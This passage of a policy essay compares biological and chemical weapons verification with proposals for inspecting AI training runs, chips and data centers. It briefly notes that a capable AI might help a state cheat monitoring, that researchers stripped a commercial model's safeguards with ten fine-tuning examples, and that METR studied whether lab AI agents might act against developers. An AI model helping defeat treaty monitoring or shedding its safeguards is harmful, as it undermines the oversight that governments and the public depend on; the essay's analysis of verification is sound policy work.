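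The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its germ weapons program to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four of the organization's sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, while their hosts insisted that all the work was peaceful or defensive. The visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but they had no proof that would have persuaded a skeptic. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that offensive work had taken place at Sverdlovsk.

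UN inspectors in Iraq had more success because they had far greater powers. After the Gulf War of 1991, they could go almost anywhere in the country. Iraq told them that a plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors doubted it, and later found that Iraq had imported many tonnes of nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. It denied putting them into weapons until August, after the official who had overseen its weapons programs defected. The inspectors needed four years to get these admissions, even though Iraq had been defeated and had no right to refuse them entry.

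### The Ad Hoc Group

At a review conference in 1991, the United States blocked talks on a protocol because it thought no international inspectorate could verify the ban. It agreed only to a study by a group of scientific experts, known as VEREX, which met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, from satellite pictures to samples taken inside laboratories. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the later talks, calls the results vague and inconclusive in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). Rosenberg, a scientist who campaigned for the protocol, cites the same study in *Allergic Reaction* (summer 2001) as showing that useful measures existed. Both readings have some basis, because the experts thought that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help.

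President Bill Clinton's administration shared the doubts about verification but thought more openness would deter some cheating. With its support, a special conference in September 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding text. The group's mandate had four parts. Western governments wanted measures to check compliance, Russia insisted on "definitions of terms and objective criteria", and developing countries insisted on provisions for the trade and scientific cooperation that Article X of the convention promises. The fourth part built on the voluntary reports that members already exchanged.

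The group started work in 1995. From 1997 it used a "rolling text", with disputed passages in square brackets. By the spring of 2001 this text ran to 343 pages. On March 30, 2001, Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian chair, tried to settle the disputes with a 218-page compromise text. The chairs of the chemical weapons and test ban negotiations had broken deadlocks in the same way.

### How the inspections would have worked

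Tóth's text would have first required each government to declare the sites most useful to a weapons maker, such as biodefense programs, maximum-containment laboratories, and vaccine plants. These declarations would not have had to include confidential details. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of sites.

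The new organization's staff would then have chosen declared sites at random for "transparency visits". Countries with more declared sites would have been more likely to receive one, but the draft limited how often inspectors could visit any country or site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. The draft also exempted many large producers of drugs and antibiotics from these visits until members reviewed the protocol, within five years of its entry into force. Inspectors could have made no more than 120 visits of all kinds a year worldwide.

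At a vaccine plant, for example, the visitors would have looked at the tanks, air filters and storage rooms, and judged whether they suited the vaccines the company said it produced. They would not have been allowed to take samples, and the host country would have controlled what they saw.

If a government found another's declaration unclear or thought it left out a site, the two would have exchanged letters and then met. If that did not settle the matter, inspectors could have made a clarification visit. The government could still have refused the visit, but that would have given other countries a reason to watch the site more closely.

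An investigation would have been the last resort, used when one member accused another of a breach. Inspectors would have gone to the scene of an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, or to a suspect facility. A facility investigation would have needed a majority of the votes cast in the organization's executive council, so an accused government could have protected itself by lobbying the council's members, as it could under the test ban treaty.

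A permanent secretariat would have collected the declarations and run the visits. The council could have taken especially grave cases straight to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council, according to an Arms Control Association outline of the text.

| | Biological convention alone | Draft protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on relevant sites | Voluntary in practice, and patchy | Compulsory for selected sites | Compulsory, based on lists of chemicals and amounts |
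| Visits without an accusation | None | Random visits to declared sites, no samples | Routine inspections, samples allowed |
| Doubts about a report | Consultation | Letters, a meeting, then a visit | Requests for clarification, through the council if necessary |
| Suspected breach | Complaint to the Security Council | Investigation, if the council approves a facility search | Challenge inspection, unless the council stops it |

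Rosenberg describes the visits' purpose as modest. They were meant to raise or remove suspicions so that governments could focus their own intelligence on the doubtful sites.

### The American objections

Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, gave Washington's answer in a speech printed in full in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He first objected that nobody could draw up a reliable list of sites. The United States alone had relevant facilities numbering "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", and they changed too often for a list to stay accurate. Declarations would therefore cover an almost random sample of the sites that mattered, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would also be in countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

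Mahley then argued that a visit would achieve nothing even at a site that was violating the convention. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which they thought most other countries would refuse, would not produce reliable information.

The visits might still expose trade secrets. A plant's total capacity can show a competitor how large a market the company expects, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment may be the reason the plant costs less to run than its rivals. The draft let companies hide this information, but Mahley warned that a company that did so often would look guilty, and that a hostile government or a competitor could take advantage of that. Biodefense raised similar worries. The United States had the largest declared program of any country in the talks, and an enemy who learned what it was working on could look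 for gaps in its defenses.

Mahley also rejected demands from other delegations that the protocol replace national export controls, and doubted that the United States would ratify the text. He said that the United States could not support the draft "even with changes", because the whole approach was wrong for biology. If he meant it, better drafting would not have saved the protocol, though it might have met his objections about export controls and ratification.

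Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that they spent the rest of the session on a report of the proceedings, but failed to agree on it because they could not decide whether it should blame the United States. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that no other country favored this and the conference broke up without a final declaration. The group has not met since.

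### What a visit can show

Mahley was right that a ban on biological weapons is easier to cheat on than a ban on chemical weapons. A few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people in a city, and equipment that fits in one room could produce that amount, as Ward points out. Instead of keeping a stockpile, a government can keep starter cultures, then take over a vaccine plant when it wants weapons and grow the agent in days. Around 2000, a Pentagon team showed how easy it is to build a production plant by making a small one in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial equipment.

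But Mahley judged the protocol by a standard that nobody had expected it to meet. American officials call a treaty verifiable only if they can detect a violation, with high confidence, before it becomes a military threat. In September 2000 Mahley told Congress that the United States had never thought the protocol would make this possible, and that its aim was openness, which could make cheating more complicated. Ten months later he told the negotiators in Geneva that uncovering illicit activity was a central objective, and faulted the text for not achieving it. Pearson and colleagues reply that the 1994 mandate, which the United States helped write, does not mention this objective.

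Pearson and colleagues estimated that a typical European country would have to declare "tens" of sites under the text, while Mahley estimated that someone could use "thousands" of American sites to make a weapon. Both estimates may be right, and the difference between them supports Mahley, because a cheat could use one of the many sites that nobody had to declare.

Random visits could hinder a biological weapons program without ever finding it. The best argument for this, reported by Rosenberg, came from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. A government that wants such weapons would like to make them inside a commercial plant, where the equipment and deliveries would look normal. If it has to declare the plant and admit inspectors, it will probably move the work to a secret site, where the same purchases are harder to explain and any discovery is more damaging.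 The effect would probably be greatest on a small country with few specialists and suppliers, and smaller on a state like the Soviet Union, which could have afforded secret sites.

Trial inspections are the most direct evidence of what the visits could do. Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits that countries other than the United States, mostly its allies, had reported to the negotiators. Half involved more than one country or had foreign observers. The conclusion in all 12 was that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that a site could protect its confidential information. The United States submitted no official reports of any trials of its own.

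These results count against Mahley's claim about trade secrets. They are much weaker evidence that inspections would catch cheating, because the hosts were cooperating and presumably had nothing to hide, and because most of the governments that ran the trials already wanted a protocol. A harder test would have simulated a weapons program at some sites and sent in inspectors who did not know which ones.

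The quarrel over standards might have been less damaging if the mandate had stated the purpose of the visits. Drafters who want inspections to make cheating slower and more expensive should write that aim into the founding text and judge trial inspections by it. Otherwise opponents can demand proof that inspectors would catch every cheat, which no inspectorate can promise.

### Companies, biodefense and a divided Washington

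Pressure from drug and biotechnology companies, which many people blamed for the American rejection of the protocol, helps explain why the text was weak but is a poor explanation for the rejection itself. American firms worried about visits, particularly about losing control of valuable strains of microbes, but by 2001 the text required less of them than the Chemical Weapons Convention required of chemical companies. Visitors could not take samples, and many of the largest drug plants were exempt at first. Rosenberg adds that inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration already saw far more than the protocol's visitors would have, and that European firms, some of them parts of the same multinationals, worked with governments that supported the protocol. By the summer of 2001, American industry groups were keeping quiet.

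Rosenberg thinks American officials used the companies' complaints to hide their own concerns, and biodefense was probably one of them. In September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, journalists revealed the Nevada germ plant and other secret projects, including a CIA copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the work as defensive and legal, but declaring it would have been awkward, and other governments might have called some of it a violation.

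The United States had also helped create the weaknesses it complained about. According to Rosenberg, it insisted on loopholes for biodefense sites, opposed declarations by production plants other than vaccine makers, and was responsible for the ban on samples. It also got the stated purpose of random visits changed from confirming that declarations were accurate to only increasing confidence that they were consistent. Rosenberg wanted the protocol to succeed and may have been too generous to the other delegations, but Mahley acknowledged in his speech that the text contained a number of provisions the United States had demanded.

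Ward, who was on the American delegation, confirms that officials in Washington were divided. Some wanted something close to the chemical convention's system, as the European Union did, while others wanted few declarations, a small organization and strong powers to investigate suspected breaches. American policy gradually moved from the second position toward a mixture of the two. By Pearson and colleagues' count, the United States submitted 16 of the more than 450 working papers, while Britain submitted 44 and South Africa 78. A delegation can object without writing papers, so these figures don't disprove Mahley's claim that his concerns were long-standing, but they do suggest that the American government had trouble deciding what it wanted.

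No one at the top settled the argument. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote an American official who later admitted that a protocol "was never a priority objective for senior political leadership". After the United States rejected the protocol, Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's National Security Council, replied that the administration would have embraced it. Even if Harris was right, the protocol would have needed 67 votes in a Senate that had rejected the nuclear test ban two years earlier.

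### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward argues that the protocol was doomed from 1994, because the mandate gave official standing to aims that the Western governments could never accept. Every delegation could point to the part of the mandate that supported its own aims and block the text until its demands were met.

In the part on definitions, Russia proposed fixed meanings for more than a dozen of the convention's terms. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed amounts of each pathogen that a facility could hold without raising suspicion. Such thresholds would have helped a cheater, who could start with a small culture and grow the rest later. Russia opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks, such as the one at Sverdlovsk.

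Iran, China, India and Pakistan led a campaign against export controls. Their proposals would have required a country to license a sale of biological equipment if the buyer promised to use it peacefully, and would have abolished the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate their export controls. Developing countries also wanted technical assistance visits to take priority over random ones. In a year with enough requests for assistance, inspectors would have made no random visits.

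Tóth's text included little of what these governments wanted. On May 4, 2001, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. Ward concludes that the talks had already reached an impasse when Mahley spoke in July.

Yet in the days before that speech, delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating countries backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson and colleagues. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that only the United States did not support the text. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, had found a generally positive mood at the end of the May session, with only a few countries reluctant to give up the old text.

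The negotiators were probably further from agreement than this support suggests. A government can accept a text as a basis for agreement and still demand large changes. American newspapers had reported in May that Washington was likely to reject the draft, so a country that disliked it could support it in July without much risk. Rosenberg, who disagrees with Ward about almost everything else, also thought that China, Iran and others were using the United States as a shield.

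The mandate made agreement harder, but Ward goes too far in calling failure inevitable. The chemical weapons negotiators had a similar dispute over export controls, and radical states and China won late concessions there too, but the treaty survived. The talks would probably have continued past the November deadline if the United States had stayed, though they might still have failed over export controls or investigations.

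### Why inspectors can enter chemical plants

Mahley accepted that inspections worked for chemical weapons. The main ingredients of a nerve agent have legitimate uses, but only a limited number of plants can make them economically, and those plants need recognizable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. Governments can list all the plants, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. The American consultants of 1946 had wanted atomic inspectors to have the same advantage.

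The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into lists, and governments declare the plants that produce or use more than a set amount. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can inspect nearly 5,000 industrial sites and visited about 240 a year before the pandemic. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration. If they take a sample, they can set their instruments to recognize only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the test does not reveal a company's other products.

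Chemical companies helped design these rules. In the United States, their main association took part in trial inspections and later lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Drug companies did less for the biological protocol, but they also had less reason to help, because the US government was not sure it wanted a protocol.

The most sensitive rules govern challenge inspections, which can take place at any site in a member state. The inspected country learns where the inspectors are going only about half a day before they arrive, and may then negotiate what they see. Under managed access, it can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of searching the whole building. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

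That last obligation prevents managed access from becoming a right to refuse. In response to American demands, the biological text dropped these rules for ordinary visits and let the host control access. The change gave companies more protection, but also made it easier for Mahley to argue that a visit to a site doing banned work would find nothing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good but incomplete record. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, with inspectors checking the work. But in the convention's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection, the strongest power it provides. A request is a public accusation, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, but none has been used on a government that was cheating.

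Syria showed what inspectors can do with the weaker powers. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors then spent years asking about gaps and contradictions in the declaration. In the ninth year, Syria was refusing a visa to their lead technical expert, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Bashar al-Assad's government had declared 27 sites. After it fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might be connected with chemical weapons.

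The government's obstruction kept inspectors from finding the missing sites, but they did establish that its account was incomplete. A false declaration is usually easier to prove than a hidden weapon, and it gives other members a specific breach to act on. The biological convention has no compulsory declarations, so members cannot use them to establish a breach. They are supposed to exchange annual reports, but a government that submits an incomplete one, or none, faces few consequences.

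### The working group since 2022

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention avoided serious talks on verification for two decades after the protocol failed. In 2022 a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of seven subjects. The group also covers trade and scientific cooperation, and it operates by consensus (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

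American policy then seemed to change. On September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel found experts divided over how much AI could help, but none who thought it could solve verification alone. He recommended treating the speech mainly as a sign that the United States might be willing to talk.

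Almost nothing came of the idea. The United States submitted no working paper on it and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical account by someone with 29 years' experience of the convention's meetings. These uses could be worthwhile, but they would not settle which buildings foreign inspectors may enter.

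On the same day, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. Early in 2026, it also objected to letting observers address the convention's meetings, according to CBW Events. It later raised the same objection in the autonomous weapons talks.

The working group's August 2026 session was meant to bring it close to a final report. Delegates had informally agreed to many paragraphs, but several objected when the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, asked them to approve the same text in the formal meeting. They argued over sanctions, the role of consensus in future bodies, and whether a fund for developing countries could take money from non-member donors such as the European Union. The United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Export controls, which had divided the Ad Hoc Group a quarter of a century earlier, were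 still deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

By the end of August, governments had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, and the group had five working days left. But governments had accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole report, so if the last few paragraphs failed, nobody would have to honor the rest. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal. Some delegates were already wondering whether to use another forum.

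The last session opened on December 7, 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even a successful session would not produce inspections, because the draft report only proposes another working group to develop ideas for verification and consider whether any should be legally binding. The Ad Hoc Group had a stronger mandate when it started in 1995, since governments had already agreed that its text would bind them.

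## Whether AI development can be inspected

In 2001 the United States argued that biology had too many relevant sites to list, that a visit could not show what a site was for, that inspectors would see trade secrets, and that any list would soon be out of date. AI is easier to inspect than biology in some of these respects and harder in others, depending largely on what inspectors are supposed to check.

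### What inspectors would check

Most proposals start with large training runs. Training is the computation that produces a model, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Such a limit is a crude filter, but developers know roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

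A developer would declare each run above the limit and keep records of it. Inspectors could then repeat part of the computation and check whether the result matches. "Proof of training" protocols would use cryptography to let inspectors confirm what the developer ran while protecting its secrets.

Inspectors would also check where AI chips are and what they are being used for. A registry could track each chip from the factory to a data center, where cameras could show whether anyone moved or tampered with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes checking a data center's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, a practice borrowed from the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a test in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip running an undeclared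 job may respond late, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

Safety tests are harder to check. Inspectors could repeat a developer's tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but rewording a question can change the result considerably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Inspectors could also check how well a company protects its models from theft. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. The third level is the lowest that would probably stop a criminal gang.

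| Subject | How inspectors would check it | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Repeat parts of a declared run, or use proof of training | Researchers have proposed protocols but not finished them |
| Location of chips | Registry from factory to data center | Feasible now, because few firms make the chips |
| Use of chips | Cameras, power and network measurements, features built into chips | Data centers already have cameras, but the other methods need more work |
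| Test results | Repeat the developer's tests | Developers and institutes run such tests, which cannot prove safety |
| Security | Audit against a fixed scale | A scale exists, but companies scored low on it in 2024 |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors. They expect inspectors could control the chips they know about, because inspectors could shut down a whole site as a last resort. The paper considers only what is technically possible and does not examine how the United States and China would check on each other.

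### How many sites matter

Only a small number of AI data centers are very large. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a research institute's database, lists 99 of them. Together they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, including power for cooling, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. The list is incomplete and mostly American. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on December 3, 2026, it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

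Random visits are far more useful when there are few sites to inspect. If an inspectorate could make 120 visits a year, the ceiling in the biological protocol, and had an illustrative 10,000 declared sites to cover, each site would have a 1.2 percent chance of being visited in a given year. The chance of at least one visit over ten years would be only about 11 percent. With an illustrative 50 declared sites, the inspectorate could visit each one an average of 2.4 times a year. Random visits would not reach undeclared sites in either case.

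More than two visits a year could still miss a forbidden training run. If the run lasts 90 days and the visits come at random times, the chance that at least one falls during the run is about 45 percent. Inspectors would therefore need cameras and records to cover the time between visits. Inspectors of vaccine plants face the same problem, but few drug companies would accept permanent cameras from an international body, whereas data centers already use cameras for their own security.

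AI could resemble the case with 50 sites or the one with 10,000, depending on how large a site must be before it has to be declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds draw more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. If only those sites had to be declared, 120 visits a year would give each a 9 to 36 percent chance of being inspected that year. The same estimate counts 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. One of the eight proposals would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which would give the inspectorate a list as unmanageable as the one the United States predicted for biology.

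### Finding sites that nobody declares

A large data center is much easier to recognize than a germ laboratory. Epoch AI searches satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, then checks permits and company statements. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 H100 chips fits in a shipping container.

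The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis with a small sample, in which a computer program found every site above the limit and missed all four below it. Some buildings above the limit may also be hard to detect. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although this design will probably become less practical as chips use more power.

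*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater data center could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, but only under demanding conditions. A government trying to hide a data center would have better options, since one in a mine would be easier to maintain and one inside an ordinary-looking factory would be easier still to set up. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

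*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Chip tracking is the clearest advantage AI inspection has over biological inspection, because a government can grow a germ arsenal from a small starter culture but has to get every chip from a supplier. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced chips, and another, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

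Tracking new chips does not account for the ones already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million. That would be enough to fill one of the largest data centers, although the missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, too few to fill a site that satellites would reliably detect.

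### Telling what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model one day and run an existing one for customers the next, and nobody can tell from outside which they are doing. Epoch AI often cannot find out which company uses a data center, because the rental contracts are secret.

An AI treaty could avoid most of this problem by limiting how much computing a training run may use, whatever its purpose, much as the American plan of 1946 would have banned national enrichment plants outright. An inspector would only have to show that a training run had exceeded the limit, whereas the ban on biological weapons offers no such simple test.

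The inspector would still have to tell training from ordinary use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says monitoring should ideally do this without being too invasive, but warns that someone could find a way to fool it. Even the suspicion that a rival had fooled it could ruin a treaty. Scher and Thiergart add that a highly capable AI might help someone cheat, and that methods able to withstand such an AI may be very difficult to build. If other methods failed, governments could turn their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but the chips would earn no income, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency.

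### What inspectors would learn about a company

A visitor to an AI company could do much more damage than a visitor to a vaccine plant, because the main product is a file that anyone can copy. Barnett puts the best openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The company's training methods are also valuable, and a competent engineer could remember many of them.

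Outside evaluators have nevertheless gained a good deal of access. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risks, had staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took no payment from the company. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training computation and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

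Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before it was published. The report states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

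This kind of managed access differs from the biological protocol's because METR saw a great deal and the restrictions applied to what it published. An AI inspectorate could work the same way, giving member governments its conclusions and a description of whatever it had to withhold. Inspectors would then have a better basis for their judgments, but governments would have to take more of those judgments on trust.

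The arrangement did leave METR free to disagree with Anthropic. After reading a private version of the company's risk report, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

How much companies withhold also seems to depend on what is being assessed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes, and says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The November assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which is much closer to what a competitor wants to know. Inspectors who only had to establish the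 size of a training run could probably do so with less information than METR saw.

METR's experience is only limited evidence that an international body could do the same. Anthropic cooperated, as the hosts of the trial visits in biology did, and it was dealing with a small group it had reason to trust. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. An international inspectorate would employ people from rival countries, and American and Chinese companies might not let inspectors from the other country see what Anthropic showed METR. Military data centers would be even harder to inspect. Barnett points out that even a government with nothing to hide would have to convince its rivals that it had no secret program there.

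### A limit that weakens every year

Data centers are built slowly enough for inspectors to keep up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time for a gigawatt data center at about two years, and satellite images can show workers clearing the land. Activity inside them changes much faster. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from early November, gives Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 as 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's database soon showed 1,246. A declaration that a government updates once a year would miss changes of that size.

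The limit on training computation is a bigger problem. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need to reach three possible limits, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. The 10^25 limit is the level at which European Union law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and two of the eight treaty proposals would ban training above 10^27.

| Site | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
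|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.5 days | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| Colossus 2 | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 10 days |

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would be fairly easy to police, since a developer would need roughly 100,000 H100s for five months to break it. A ban above 10^25 FLOP would be much harder to police, because a developer could break it in the same time at a site too small for satellites to pick out. The higher limit is useful only as long as models below it are not dangerous.

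That will not last, because better methods and data reduce the computing needed to reach any given level of ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the requirement falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60. It comes from MIRI, an institute that wants governments to be able to restrain AI. If Ho's guess is right, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in two years, so 1,000 H100s could train what now requires 100,000. The same hundredfold drop would take almost seven years at a factor of 2 and about thirteen months at a factor of 60.

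These estimates may exaggerate what a small hidden site could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones, so a cheat with few chips would gain less. But this result is extrapolated from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23. Ho also thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, including data produced by stronger models. A small site could use that data once someone else had trained the stronger model.

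Drafters can plan for the limit to fall. In one proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, members meet at least once a year to revise the limit, and some researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. But each cut brings more sites under inspection, and eventually there are too many to inspect. Barnett would slow this down by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett also suggests that inspectors track leading researchers and interview them about their work, which would be more intrusive than anything in the biological protocol.

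The largest training runs are becoming easier to detect. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A treaty that requires leading developers to report their largest runs can therefore raise its computing threshold over time and keep its list of sites short, but a treaty meant to keep everyone from acquiring a particular dangerous capability has to lower its threshold.

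### Models outside the data center

Training is also the last stage at which inspectors have such an advantage. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a few chips can then run it. If a developer promises to delete a dangerous model, inspectors can watch it erase one copy but cannot know whether others exist. Hidden copies are a worse problem than hidden starter cultures because files don't need cold storage and don't die.

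Many capable models are already public, and their users can change them. Gomes reports that by 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, some small enough to run on a home computer. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes cites, researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A change that small would fall below any limit on computing, and earlier safety tests would provide little information about the altered model. The researchers did this to a commercial model through its developer's service, so keeping models private would not solve the problem either.

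An inspectorate that had to control how people use existing models would therefore face all the difficulties of inspecting biology and some new ones. It might still be able to watch the heaviest users. Many recent models do better when they work on a problem for longer, which takes more computing. Barnett suggests that if dangerous uses need a lot of computing, they may be possible only in large data centers that inspectors already monitor.

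## Giving states a reason to join: technology transfer, money and trade

Most governments have no frontier AI for inspectors to look at. A treaty limiting it would change little for them today, but they would give up the chance to catch up later and would help pay for a system aimed mainly at a few richer countries. Governments in that position have usually asked for access to the technology in return.

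The best-known version of this bargain is in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and the treaty gives them a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar provision on exchange, and developing countries spent much of the protocol talks trying to make it more specific.

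Governments of countries that have a technology will readily sign a general promise to share it, but they resist committing to what they will hand over, to whom and by when. Often the technology isn't theirs to give, because companies hold the patents and engineers have much of the knowledge needed to run a factory. Governments also worry about helping a competitor, or an enemy if the technology is dual-use.

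### Five attempts at the UN

At a UN conference on science and technology for development in Vienna in August 1979, developing countries asked for a fund of $2 billion by 1985, rising to $4 billion by 1990. The conference's Vienna Programme of Action led instead to an interim fund with a target of $250 million for its first two years. Contributions were voluntary, and donors pledged less than a quarter of the target. A permanent "financing system" followed in 1982, but donors never gave it the larger sums it was designed to handle, and it shrank into a minor trust fund for small projects.

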